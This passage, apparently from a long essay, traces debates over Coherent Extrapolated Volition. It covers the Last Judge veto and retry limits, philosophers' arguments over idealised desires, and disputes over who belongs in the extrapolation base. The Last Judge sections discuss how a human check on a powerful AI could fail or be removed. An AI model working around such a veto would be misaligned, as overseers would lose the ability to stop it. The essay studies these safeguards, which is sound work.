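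This is why Yudkowsky proposed letting a sufficiently strong win rewrite the initial dynamic completely. He did not say how strong, which also matters in the case of the selfish majority. If 80 per cent is enough to rewrite everything, it is also enough to expel the other 20. A higher requirement protects the minority but makes the programmers' mistakes harder to correct. Designers could make it easier to admit members than to expel them, but they would then be deciding in advance which changes of membership are more dangerous.

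### The Last Judge

If the initial dynamic gives a terrible answer, somebody may need to stop it. Yudkowsky's general rule was that programmers should not trust any part of the system until they see that it works better than they do. He was unsure whether this would require a Last Judge to inspect the predicted outcome. If it did, the judge would return only a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

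The judge's job would be very hard, because a good future may look terrible to people in the present. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He thinks even a good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies people now. A judge who stopped the machine whenever he was horrified would therefore stop every good outcome too. In the case of the infants, the judge might see weeping parents, read wise-sounding justifications for what had happened to their children, and have to decide whether to shut the machine down.

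Arbital uses the ancient Greeks to illustrate the dangers of inspecting the outcome and of not inspecting it. If they looked, they might overrule it because it contained no glorious deaths in combat. If they refused on principle to look, they might miss a fault in their program that was about to turn the world into paperclips. Arbital suggests that one person should look and that, if that person rejects the outcome by answering 0, the programmers should learn nothing else. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off when the answer is 0. The programmers would then have no description of the rejected future to help them design one they liked better.

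Yudkowsky's ban on steering has the same purpose. Programmers may not adjust a running CEV, but they may refuse to take part, vote among themselves to destroy the AI, or leave the decision to the Last Judge. Once they have irrevocably started the AI, they have no further special role.

### Why the team gets about three attempts

A team that stops the machine can try again with a different extrapolation. Yudkowsky's possible replacements include an idealised generic human, with or without an initial push towards altruism, and an imaginary civilisation of genetically varied people in the "99% niceness bracket". He limits the team to about three attempts because continuing until a result suited the programmers would be gerrymandering.

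He permits a narrower search when people's extrapolated wishes do not agree. The machine may extrapolate further or switch between two orders of evaluation, as long as it looks only for agreement and accepts an adequate result rather than seeking the best one. It must also be able to conclude that humanity does not want anything in particular.

Arbital adds a practical reason for the limit. If a team needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Suppose every version has a serious flaw, and the judge has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that a flawed version passes is then about 27 per cent over three attempts and 72 per cent over twelve.

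Yudkowsky's replacements are less neutral than his limit on their number. To extrapolate unusually nice people, the programmers would have to choose those people by their own test of niceness. Samantha Atkins had proposed something similar, and Yudkowsky had rejected it. He reserves this option for an emergency, but by that he means a case where he thinks humanity's own answer is too bad to accept.

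### Whether the judge is an outside standard

The Last Judge does bring back an outside standard, because he judges the outcome by his own views, which may differ from humanity's extrapolated volition. If there is only one attempt, he can reject the outcome but cannot replace it with one he prefers. A judge who rejects two versions and accepts a third has chosen one future out of three, so the limit on retries also keeps him from using his veto to select the outcome.

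Although a defender of written rights could say that a ban on torture also only rejects outcomes, the machine would take the ban into account while working out what to do, and would look for a plan that satisfied the ban's wording. The judge sees the plan only when it is finished, and he can object to something that nobody thought to prohibit. These are good reasons to prefer a judge to a list of rights, but they concern how designers should apply a standard and do not show that designers can do without one.

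Having the machine extrapolate the judge as well might make him wiser, but *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a later post about this version, argues that it would not make the safeguard reliable. The designers would have to choose how to improve the judge, a man called Steve, and there is no objectively correct way to do it. If they misunderstood what a human mind is, the result might be based on Steve's neurons but know that it was not human. It might see that the machine's goal was terrible and still feel that it had no business vetoing a human project. The real Steve would not stop the project either, because he had not noticed the problem.

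The post also considers requiring the improved judge to approve of the method that produced him, which resembles Yudkowsky's own demand that the procedure be consistent under reflection. This test could select the wrong judge. One possible result, called Dave, might approve of a method exactly when it produces Dave. He would pass automatically, while every reasonable version of Steve might fail by objecting to a test that favours minds like Dave's. Dave would then represent Steve because Steve would have rejected him on reflection.

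The post also points out that people can remove a judge. After several refusals, a careful team that feared a more dangerous rival might decide its judge was faulty and launch without him. Yudkowsky says the programmers can always say no until the final launch and leave humanity no worse off, but that is true only if nobody else is about to launch something worse.

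## 2005 to 2009: whether idealising people's wishes is itself arbitrary

CEV's designers must decide what would make everyone in the extrapolation base wiser, just as the designers who wanted a wiser Steve had to decide this for him. Moral philosophers had long argued over a version of this problem, because several of their theories explain what is good or right by what an improved person would want. In 2005 one of them asked why such theories should rely on the wishes of an improved person rather than those of the actual person. Without a good answer, "knew more" and the other conditions in Yudkowsky's formula would be no better justified than the standards he refused to write into the machine.

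### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Roderick Firth suggested in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them all, takes no sides and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person.

Peter Railton's 1986 theory begins with a particular person instead. Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, and for Railton this makes clear fluids good for him. The informed Lonnie is an *ideal adviser*. CEV is closer to Railton's theory than to Firth's, because each volition belongs to an actual person before the machine combines it with others.

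Both theories allow for mistakes. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes someone who doesn't desire pineapple but would love it if she tried it. Eating it could still be good for her, despite her present indifference. A blog post, *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), makes a similar point about right and wrong. If a person's disapproval were enough to make something wrong for her, she could never be mistaken and would have no reason to reflect.

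A theory of this kind is *subjective* if it holds that the informed wish makes the thing good. On such a theory, the pineapple is good for her because she would want it. Someone who rejects the theory can still agree that informed wishes are useful evidence of what is good, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever but doesn't cause it.

### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, compares improving a person's wishes with improving a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a better watch will track it more closely. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a dying battery would be right whatever it showed, and nobody would have this reason to charge it.

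The natural reason for consulting better-informed people is likewise that they are more likely to be right. Defenders of a subjective theory cannot give this reason, because on their view these people have nothing to be right about except their own wishes. If the defenders rely on actual wishes, their rationale is simple, but they must conclude that milk is good for Lonnie. If they rely on improved wishes, they reach better conclusions but must explain why those wishes count and the actual ones do not.

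Enoch considers other reasons for idealising people's wishes. One is that improved wishes give the verdicts most of us accept, but many possible theories would give those verdicts, and choosing one only because it fits is ad hoc. The philosopher David Lewis had suggested that idealising copies what people already do, since someone who is unsure about an option tries to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that the option has a value for them to discover. He concedes that his objection does not defeat a theory that admits ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers a tidier replacement.

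CEV's defenders face the same difficulty when someone asks why the machine should extrapolate at all. If they answer that people who know more are better judges of what is good, they imply that some things are good independently of the extrapolation, and a critic who has other evidence about those things may use it to challenge the result. If they say instead that extrapolated wishes determine what is good, the critic has no independent standard to appeal to, but the defenders can no longer recommend extrapolation for its accuracy.

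Yudkowsky expected extrapolated people to discover any mistake in how humans treat chimpanzees, which fits the first answer. The defenders' claim that nobody should impose a standard that extrapolated people would reject fits the second answer better.

The defenders can also take an option that Enoch leaves open, and present CEV as a plan for a machine rather than an account of what "good" has always meant. This suits Yudkowsky, who wanted a question that a machine could answer. But a designer still needs a reason to prefer this plan to others, and that reason will rest on something she already accepts, such as fairness or caution.

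### Sobel's ice cream

Sobel thought that Enoch had missed the obvious explanation. Testers who want to find out which ice cream somebody likes best might have her cleanse her palate between samples, check that she is about equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. They can take these precautions without considering which answer they would like to get. The precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and the testers need not believe that she has a correct favourite apart from what she likes.

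He defends informed wishes in the same way. Information gives a person what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of life with the thing she is considering. If she wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Informed wishes are for the thing as it really is, which gives a subjective theory its own reason to count them.

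Sobel also doubts that philosophers idealise people to reach conclusions they have already chosen. Full information would be a poor tool for this, he argues, because it is very hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch claims that subjectivists should favour actual wishes by default, because a person's good must connect with her as she is now. Sobel rejects this claim. He replies that people ask locals which restaurants are good, and that it would be odd for them to refuse the advice because the desires it produced might be alien to them.

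This is a good defence of "knew more", because it shows how designers can improve someone's information without first deciding what she should want. But CEV also changes wishes that don't rest on false beliefs. If Fred sees in perfect detail what Steve's death would be like, he may want it even more, and nothing in the forecast puts his wish to be free of hatred above the hatred itself.

An anonymous referee raised another doubt about the ice cream example. The taster had all along wanted a flavour she would enjoy, so the test may only have told her how to get it. That would not justify using information to change which things people want for their own sake. Sobel replies that Enoch does not rely on this distinction, since Enoch thinks a theory that counts only some actual desires also needs a rationale. The reply works against Enoch, but someone else could still raise the referee's objection.

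Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the dispute continued. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued that subjectivism itself requires some idealising, though not in the way most subjectivists think. Jurjako (2026) was still defending idealised wishes against actual ones in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*.

### First kisses and fully informed people

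It may be impossible to give anyone a perfect forecast of every life open to her. Sobel himself had argued this in 1994, and Connie Rosati and others raised similar doubts. In Sobel's example, an adviser comparing all the first kisses a person might have would need to know what each was like. But after several of them, the adviser could not experience the next as a first kiss.

The designers could make the adviser forget each kiss before the next. That would produce many separate first impressions, but nobody could compare them. If the designers restored all the memories at the end, the adviser making the comparison would remember hundreds of kisses and might find any one of them trivial.

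In a 1995 paper, Rosati questioned the adviser's authority. How a life strikes someone depends partly on her character and past experience. An adviser who knew what every possible life was like would have her own point of view, and it is not obvious why a shy person's good should depend on what that adviser prefers.

CEV can tolerate some disagreement between models of the same person, because Yudkowsky treats the disagreement as spread and gives the wish less weight. But spread measures only the variation among the models the designers run. If they show every model the same lives in the same order, the models may agree because of that order, and the machine will wrongly treat their agreement as a settled wish.

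Fully informed people may also disagree with one another. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that the desires of fully rational people would converge, and Sobel replied in 1999 that Smith had not given good reason to expect this. For example, one person might put her family before strangers while another gives them equal weight, even though each knows all the facts and holds her view consistently.

CEV doesn't need people's extrapolated wishes to converge on everything, since the machine acts only where they cohere. But the more those wishes differ, the more the result can depend on who is in the base. If they were identical, designers could extrapolate Dennis alone and get the right result for everybody.

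### Pies, pebbles and where justification starts

Yudkowsky took up the charge of arbitrariness again in 2008, in a series of posts about reasoning and morality. In July he considered someone who keeps asking for a further justification. If this person asks why we expect the future to resemble the past, we can reply that this expectation has usually worked, but the reply already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. He also imagined minds that believe the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. If someone asked why they kept a rule that always failed them, they would answer that it had never worked before.

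Yudkowsky concluded that every justification starts from a mind that already reasons in some way. You cannot argue a rock into thinking or step outside your own mind to check it. The best you can do is examine your mind with all the intelligence you have. This does not make all starting points equal, because anyone who judges them equal is also relying on a mind that already reasons in some way.

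In August Yudkowsky applied the idea to morality. In his example, five people in the woods find a pie that nobody baked, and one of them, Dennis, insists that it is fair for him to have all of it. Yudkowsky argues that if "fair" meant only "what everyone can be convinced is fair", the word would be empty, because it would not specify what anyone was being convinced of. He thinks that fairness has a meaning of its own, that each person should get a fifth, and that refusing Dennis is not arbitrary. Demanding to choose the method of division instead would not help Dennis, because that demand is unfair too.

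Yudkowsky then imagines the Pebblesorters, a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose sizes are prime numbers. They would split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19, and think music pointless because it doesn't help with the sorting. In his view, humans ask what is right while Pebblesorters ask which heaps are correct, so their answers don't conflict. He says an act is arbitrary when you would expect a justification for it and there isn't one, so sorting pebbles is arbitrary by the human standard but not by the Pebblesorters' standard. He says he sides with the human standard because he thinks it is right, not because it is human.

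Some readers objected that a Pebblesorter could defend sorting in the same way. One complained that if humans and Pebblesorters came into conflict, the better-armed species would win. Yudkowsky accepts that each species can use its own terms consistently, but he does not accept that this makes human morality arbitrary. He is right that people may rely on an argument even if it would not persuade every possible mind.

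However, this lets Samantha Atkins appeal to wisdom just as it lets Yudkowsky appeal to fairness. Someone who wants to include chimpanzees in the base could likewise appeal to their suffering, and Yudkowsky would have to answer with reasons about chimpanzees.

The pie also has to be divided among a known number of people. One reader asked whether five companions who had stayed at base camp should get a share, and then asked about starving children in India. Another suggested dividing by body weight, which would give Big Joe more than Tiny Anny. Giving each of N people an equal share is a clear rule only after someone has decided who is included in N and why everyone should get the same amount. In CEV, the corresponding decisions are who belongs in the extrapolation base and how much weight each member gets.

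### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks which improved version of himself he should trust. He supposes that a fully informed person might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and he calls this version of himself Galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something he cannot explain to the actual Joe. Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness, but when Joe asks whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no.

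Joe could create this world or one full of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. In the story, Joe has no way to tell whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious that Joe cannot see or has become an alien whose wishes no longer matter to Joe.

Someone who can accurately predict how an experience would change her still has to decide whether the change would be an improvement. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a novel with no false statements or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist may know that it would do the same to her, but she has to decide whether it would give her a better understanding of life or damage her character.

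Carlsmith considers where a rule for choosing between such procedures could come from:

- Facts alone may be too weak. People who eventually learn everything might reach different conclusions because they learned it in a different order, and the facts don't tell them how much an attractive principle should count against a cherished intuition.
- A person's actual attitudes may conflict with one another. If they fix the procedure anyway, her present views about how to improve herself can never be found mistaken.
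- A person's improved attitudes cannot choose the procedure that produces them without circularity. A procedure can also approve of itself too easily. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

Yudkowsky tries to avoid this circle by starting with the actual Fred and improving him step by step. Carlsmith worries that this process has no obvious place to stop. Ten copies of Joe might think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten would reject after thinking for as long. But a hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten would miss, and a further group could check their work. Yudkowsky would stop when the answers stop changing, but those answers may still be mistaken.

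Yudkowsky's idea of distance gives Joe some protection. Joe can't comprehend the mirror world, so the machine would give little weight to Galaxy Joe's demand for it, and Joe could probably keep the puppies. But someone must decide how fast weight falls as distance grows, and that decision helps determine which world Joe gets. The extrapolation could revise the rate later, but Galaxy Joe and a version of Joe who had only read a few more books would probably want different rates.

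Carlsmith thinks people can live with much of this uncertainty. Few of his plausible improved selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so their agreement against it is useful. Where they disagree, he would treat them as advisers and choose for himself which to follow. He could reject an adviser even if every reasonable procedure led to that same adviser.

This is good advice for an individual, but a machine acting for everyone cannot follow it in the same way. Joe can ignore Galaxy Joe as long as Galaxy Joe only gives advice. Once the machine acts on extrapolated wishes, Joe keeps that freedom only if the designers guarantee it or the other people whose wishes are extrapolated choose to let him keep it. Christian Rovner had asked for much the same guarantee in 2004.

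### Which parts of the formula need an outside standard

The designers choose the conditions in Yudkowsky's formula before the extrapolation runs, so every condition is a standard imposed from outside it, but some are much easier to defend than others.

"Knew more" needs the least defence, because the designers can tell Fred which box holds the diamond without having any view about diamonds. The order in which he learns things can still matter, as the first kisses show. "Thought faster" also needs little defence when it only helps Fred reach a goal he already has. It needs more defence when he must choose between two principles he cares about, because he then needs a way of weighing them, and thinking faster does not give him one.

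If extrapolation asks what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were", Fred's wish to be free of hatred overrules his hatred. Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should have this authority, when both are just desires. Fred might reply that he identifies with the wish and is ashamed of the hatred. But another man might be proud of his hatred and ashamed of his mercy, and the same rule would remove his mercy.

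To work out what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", the designers must choose who meets whom, for how long and under what conditions. If people instead judge for themselves which influences to leave out, their judgment may depend on the influences they have already met.

Defenders can still say that these standards are less intrusive than a list of approved values. A person who rejects Atkins's idea of wisdom may be glad to have her own wishes better informed. That is a good reason to prefer CEV to a machine built around Atkins's idea. But defenders who give this reason are claiming that one set of outside standards is better than another, so they cannot also dismiss a critic's proposal simply because it contains one.

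The case for informing people's wishes does not settle whose wishes to inform. A chimpanzee that reaches for a fruit without knowing that it is rotten makes the same kind of mistake as Fred with his boxes. Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put a dog down should consult a version of the dog with a brain the size of a galaxy. It seems strange to give that creature much authority over what is good for the dog, which is a reason to hesitate before extrapolating animals very far. Anyone who excludes animals for this reason must explain why Galaxy Joe has more authority over Joe than the enhanced dog has over the original.

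## 2011 to 2013: the charge that the choice of minds is arbitrary

In October 2011 the LessWrong user Phlebas suggested in *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* that the machine should extrapolate a small group of distinguished people instead of everyone alive. The post keeps most of Yudkowsky's plan and his aim of benefiting humanity, but treats the extrapolation base as a means to that end, so on this view designers should pick whichever base is most likely to give a good result. Commenters soon brought up dolphins and wasps, and by January 2013 critics were asking whether anyone could justify starting with living humans at all.

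### The case for Nobel laureates

Phlebas nominated Nobel Prize winners as the base for the extrapolation, preferably excluding Peace Prize winners. One reason was that they come quickly to mind, whereas a group such as the programmers would "seem too arbitrary" to win support. A commenter imagined aliens who make every human vote in isolation for a moral spokesman and kill everyone who votes for a loser. The Pope and the Dalai Lama would probably get the most votes, at least in the West, but the commenter did not think that being an obvious choice made either of them a good base.

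The practical reasons for using only laureates are better. Scanning seven billion brains might be far too expensive, and some people would refuse. Laureates are fairly alike, so their extrapolated wishes should conflict less, and the machine would be more likely to reach an answer. An easier project could also finish sooner, before a careless team built something dangerous. Phlebas also expected laureates to be kinder than average, and noted that Yudkowsky had admitted most of humanity might not turn out nice.

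Other users doubted that laureates are especially kind. Laureates stand out mainly for intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to give everyone, and great science is no sign of good character. One user suggested that designers could choose people by lottery if cost is the problem. If 60 per cent of humanity would support a policy after extrapolation, about 95 in 100 random samples of 1,000 people would show support between 57 and 63 per cent. A lottery would therefore avoid nearly all the scanning without favouring anyone, so the case for choosing laureates depends on their being kinder or more alike than other people.

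Yudkowsky had asked designers to follow the advice they would give to al-Qaeda programmers. Phlebas would tell those programmers to extrapolate all of humanity but would still choose laureates, reasoning that laureates are better than humanity as a whole and al-Qaeda's nominees are worse. Phlebas thought leaving people out mattered little compared with the amount of joy and suffering at stake. A commenter replied that if one team extrapolated its own favourites, it would encourage rival teams to do the same, and everyone might end up worse off than if all the teams had extrapolated humanity as a whole. Phlebas accepted this as a reason to include everyone, and thought it would become important if rival projects were likely.

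The argument then moved to uploads, human minds that may one day run on computers. They don't exist yet, so they would have no vote, and Phlebas wanted designers to weigh their interests separately. A commenter gave the defenders' reply in its shortest form, that "CEV is inclusive". If we care about uploads, the commenter argued, the extrapolation will take account of them better than we can, unless "desirability" means something arbitrary that has nothing to do with volition.

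Phlebas answered that it depends who "we" are. Suppose all the designers care about uploads, but only 20 per cent of humanity would care after extrapolation. The commenter's sentence is true if "we" means the designers and the machine extrapolates only them. If the machine extrapolates humanity, the designers' concern may count for very little. The commenter's reply sounds convincing because readers who care about uploads naturally include themselves in "we", and then assume that the people being extrapolated care as well.

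### Dolphins, chimpanzees and parasitic wasps

One user pointed out that people care about each other, so someone in the base would object to leaving out almost any human. Another remarked that his dog was included through him. But the first user added that a biologist who spends all day with chimpanzees would be disappointed to find that her friends were not included in their own right.

One user who defended extrapolating only from humans suspected that nobody could extrapolate the wishes of simpler creatures. Another user found this "awfully convenient" and asked what evidence there was that humans are complex enough for this and dolphins aren't. This user thought any technique that worked on humans would probably work on many other species.

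The defender replied that the lack of a threshold was the problem. If designers include dolphins and chimpanzees, the same reasoning applies to parrots and dogs, then to rodents and octopuses, and eventually to caterpillars and parasitic wasps. The extrapolation would then have to work out what a wasp would want if it understood what it does to other creatures in the extrapolation base.

The wasp is a good example because its young eat other insects alive. If extrapolation gives the wasp concern for caterpillars, the designers have added a wish it never had. If extrapolation gives it only knowledge, it may want more caterpillars. So "what the wasp would want" depends heavily on how the designers extrapolate it.

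But this is a reason to hesitate over wasps, not over dolphins. Countries let adults vote but not infants, although children become adults gradually. Designers could likewise include the clear cases and argue about the rest. The user who had asked about dolphins also separated two worries that the slippery slope argument combines. It may be impossible to extrapolate an animal's wishes, or the wishes may conflict with each other once extrapolated. The user had much the same worry about conflict among humans.

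### Why humans, and not one man's friends

In January 2013 a user of a LessWrong open thread asked why CEV should extrapolate only present human beings, and not past and future ones as well. The user also asked why the designers should choose humans, when they could choose mammals, males or the friends of Eliezer Yudkowsky. The user had raised the matter before and met indifference or hostility.

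The questioner wanted to know what justifies letting present humans' preferences decide, and separated this from the question of why we should value only present people. A defender can easily answer the second question by saying that we also care about our grandchildren and about animals, so the extrapolation will look after them. But the defender is then already assuming that present humans' preferences decide, and that everyone else matters only as far as present humans happen to value them.

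Any group, including Yudkowsky's friends, can give the same answer. Opponents of votes for women argued that husbands and fathers already looked after women's interests. Even when a husband did, that did not explain why he should have a vote and his wife should not.

Some users did offer a justification. One suggested that humans may be the only ones who can reason about their own preferences. The questioner objected that some humans can't. Another user observed that society gives such people guardians and does not let them vote, but the questioner pointed out that CEV includes them anyway. The ability to reason about one's preferences therefore can't be what defines the base.

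Another reply was that human minds are the only source of complex values, which nobody could write out line by line. Yudkowsky had told Samantha Atkins much the same in 2004. This reply explains why designers must start from some human minds, but not why they should ignore a chimpanzee's simpler wishes.

One user gave a frankly selfish answer: he wanted the machine to follow his own values, and would have liked it to extrapolate only him. Another wanted every sentient being in the base, including ants and beetles if they turn out to be sentient. A critic told the second man that his "should" merely expressed his own preference about the base, which other people did not share. That is true, but it is equally true of somebody who says the base should be human. (Yudkowsky later gave a fuller defence of leaving other mammals out at the start.)

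### Tomasik's critique

Brian Tomasik's *CEV: a utilitarian critique* made the charge of arbitrariness most bluntly. Pablo (2013), another LessWrong user, posted it on 26 January because Tomasik was too busy to answer comments. Tomasik cares a great deal about suffering, a little about happiness and not at all about anything else. People often asked him why he campaigned about wild animal suffering when CEV would presumably discover the problem and deal with it.

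He replied that CEV would almost certainly never happen, because an army or a company would build its own values into the machine. He also thought he would dislike the result if it did happen. He called the set of minds "totally arbitrary" and inferred that the output would be arbitrary too. He asked why the set should include only humans, and not animals, the dead, people who might have been born but weren't, or even minds that want only paperclips or as much suffering as possible. He argued that designers are already putting their own values into the process wherever they draw the line.

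Tomasik added that even after choosing the minds, designers would have astronomically many ways to extrapolate them. Evolution and upbringing leave each person with many scattered intuitions about what matters, and the result could differ drastically depending on which ones the procedure happened to make more prominent. He also didn't expect everyone to agree after long thought, since people who have thought hard about abortion still disagree about whether it is wrong.

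Accidents have also shaped the list of living humans. Some readers suspected that CEV would cancel out any attempt to rig it by winning converts beforehand. Tomasik asked where the cancelling would stop. There are many Catholics partly because their church discouraged birth control, and there are no dinosaurs because an asteroid hit the Earth. If designers correct the extrapolation base for one of these influences, they need a reason for not correcting for the others.

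In a note covering 2013 and 2014, Tomasik wrote that he had grown more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between people with different values. He still feared what CEV might conclude, but thought that cooperating means not getting everything you want. If CEV is a compromise, its base only has to be a list of members that the parties can accept, even if it isn't the one correct list. Humans may well accept a base of living humans, but animals can't negotiate, so they will be included only if some human asks for it.

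### Whether an arbitrary base makes the output arbitrary

Tomasik's inference does not hold in general, because an arbitrary choice makes the result arbitrary only if a different choice would have changed it. If designers chose 1,000 people by lottery, their choice would be arbitrary, but any other 1,000 would probably have given nearly the same answer.

A commenter called jimrandomh replied under Pablo's post that Tomasik had overlooked the parts of CEV that are specified. Because of these, he argued, the possible results are fewer than all possible value systems, even though other parts are left open. Another commenter, V_V, asked what was left once you had removed the set of people, the method of extrapolation and the rule for combining wishes. He added that for any value system some people hold, you could extrapolate just those people and get it back, unless the extrapolation did something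 funny.

Both have a point. Suppose a machine doubles any whole number typed into it. The result will always be even, but whoever types the number can still choose which even number comes out. Similarly, the rest of CEV may usefully rule out values that rest on mistakes or contradict themselves, but whoever chooses the base can still choose among the values that remain.

The answer on abortion may depend on whose minds are in the base. In the same reply, jimrandomh hoped that some people's wish to prevent others from having abortions would be outweighed by the others' wish to choose, and that the machine would make most pregnancies wanted ones. Another commenter answered that this already left out some potential minds. If designers included them, the wish to choose might be outweighed by the wish to live. The answer may therefore change even though nobody in this example has made a factual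 mistake for extrapolation to correct.

One commenter concluded that the only "we" that isn't arbitrary is all minds. This avoids drawing a line between species, but someone still has to choose how much each mind counts. Tomasik used round figures of 10¹⁸ insects and 10¹⁰ humans, or 100 million insects per person. If insects have minds and every mind counts equally, humans hardly matter. If each insect counts for a billionth of a human, all the insects together count for a tenth as much as humanity. And if "all minds" includes every possible mind, then for each one that wants something there is another that wants the opposite, and probably nothing would cohere.

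Tomasik's word "totally" is also too strong, since a designer who draws the line according to her values has a reason for drawing it there. The defenders' usual reply, that the critic's own standard is arbitrary too, has little force against Tomasik, because he openly prefers his own values and never claimed to be neutral. It has more force against a critic who wants chimpanzees in the base and presents this choice as neutral.

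Yudkowsky's rule that the machine should act only where wishes cohere would stop many arbitrary differences between methods of extrapolation from deciding the future, but it would not protect against a bias that every method shares.

### Ancient Greeks and slave owners

A more ambitious reply came up in the January discussion. One user thought that modern Westerners would probably hate what CEV produced from the Europeans alive in 1300, and that our descendants might hate what it produced from us. Another answered that good extrapolation should prevent this, because the process would determine most of the outcome and the starting group would matter little. On this view, extrapolating humans from different periods, such as the ancient Greeks and people today, would give about the same result.

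If that is right, Tomasik's inference fails for any choice among human groups. But the reply assumes that the Greeks differ from us because of ignorance or too little thought, and that correcting these would not make them love glory in battle more consistently. Philosophers had already questioned whether fully informed people would converge. One participant suggested that "had grown up farther together" could help, since social change is what led from Greek values to ours. But he recognized that this treats history as if it could have gone only one way, when a simulated Greece might develop into something quite unlike the modern world.

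In another discussion, a LessWrong user argued that the extrapolated volition of nineteenth-century slave owners in the American South would value black and white people about equally. Otherwise, the user said, either the facts would have to justify racism or the owners' basic standards of reasoning would have to be radically unlike ours. Society had abandoned the owners' beliefs fairly quickly, which the user took as evidence that new information could change such people's values.

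This is plausible for owners who defended slavery with false claims about black people, because their defence fails once they know the facts. It is less convincing for an owner who knows the facts and cares more about his own family's wealth and rank than about the people he enslaves. He can reason perfectly well about how to keep that wealth and rank. The history is also weaker evidence than it looks. Slavery in the South ended after the owners lost a war, and many of the people who later held better views were born afterwards. Their views show what a different upbringing can do, but not what the owners would have concluded by thinking longer. Another user did not expect the extrapolation to endorse slavery, but would not have been hugely surprised if it had.

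Strong extrapolation would also make Tomasik's point about method more pressing. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much a group cares about strangers, with one group at 20 and another at 80. A procedure that moves each group nine tenths of the way to 50 leaves them at 47 and 53. One that moves them nine tenths of the way to 70 leaves them at 65 and 71. The choice of group makes a difference of 6 under either procedure, while the choice of procedure makes a difference of 18. The order in which the machine teaches people things could have the same effect, even if no designer writes down a target. If the groups converge, they may have discovered the same truth, or the procedure may only have pushed them the same way.

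Anyone who believes the starting group hardly matters has one less reason to keep the base narrow. Adding the enslaved people changes nothing if the slave owners would reach the same conclusions as them, and is necessary if they would not. However, the user who made the claim about the Greeks made it only for humans, and a chimpanzee that knew more and thought longer might reach very different conclusions from ours.

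## 2014 to 2016: the defence of starting from all living humans

Tomasik's question about why the base should include only humans got a fuller answer over the next few years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom left the choice of base to the designers in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Arbital's article on CEV, which lists Yudkowsky as its main editor, argued that the designers should choose all humans now alive.

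Bostrom points out that "everybody" is too imprecise, because designers would still have to decide whether to include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, future people, animals and digital minds. One option he suggests is to start with the adults alive when the designers create the machine, and let those adults' extrapolated volitions decide whether to include others. He thinks the exact boundary may not matter much, because borderline cases such as fetuses are relatively few. That argument is weaker for children, who are roughly three in ten of the people now alive, and for animals, which far outnumber humans.

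Bostrom also saw a risk for those outside the extrapolation base. If the machine acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds even if most people in the base wanted it.

### Three replies about mammals

Arbital gives three reasons for not including all mammals at the start. One is caution, because including them could make an error permanent.

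Another objection to including animals is that their extrapolated wishes might be terrible. Arbital gives the example of animals outvoting humanity and choosing a world in which the animals now alive become God-Emperors and rule over other animals that suffer. Anyone who wanted to include animals out of pity would be appalled by that outcome.

The remaining reason is fairness between people. Some humans may not care about animals even after extrapolation, and Arbital says programmers have no particular reason to listen to those who do care rather than those who don't. Arbital would give each person an equal share of influence and let animal lovers use theirs to protect animals. This follows the model of Bostrom's parliament, in which a delegate can use much of her limited influence on a decision she cares a great deal about.

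Suppose 100 people each have ten votes to divide between whether to protect animals and how to run cities. Ten animal lovers put all their votes into protection, giving it 100. The other 90 people each cast one vote against it and keep nine for the cities. Protection wins by 100 to 90, but the animal lovers have no votes left for the cities. If the animals had their own votes, the animal lovers might not have had to give up so much of their say in how cities are run. Arbital accepts that they would lose this influence and calls the loss reasonable when most people do not share their concern.

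### When leaving animals out "wasn't right"

Arbital claims that adding mammals "wasn't right" if extrapolated humans would decline to do so. Whether this is true depends on what "right" means, and on Arbital's own theory, a speaker's extrapolated volition fixes what that speaker means by the word. Suppose Anna would want chimpanzees in the base after extrapolation, and nine tenths of humanity would not. On this theory, Anna would be correct to say that including them is right. The majority's refusal would show that she was wrong only if everyone meant the same thing by "right", and Arbital says elsewhere that people probably do not all embody the same moral questions. Its argument about fairness also allows that one person may care about animals after extrapolation when another does not.

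The claim therefore begs the question against Anna, and against anyone who thinks we owe something to a chimpanzee regardless of what we would want. It is fair to use against someone who already agrees that what is right is whatever nearly all humans would settle on, or who expects her own extrapolated self to side with the majority.

Defenders could make the weaker claim that Anna has some reason to suspect she is mistaken if nearly everyone else would disagree with her after learning more and thinking longer. But she has less reason to defer to them if they would lose something by agreeing with her, such as meat or a road through the forest.

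### Why the same caution would exclude most people

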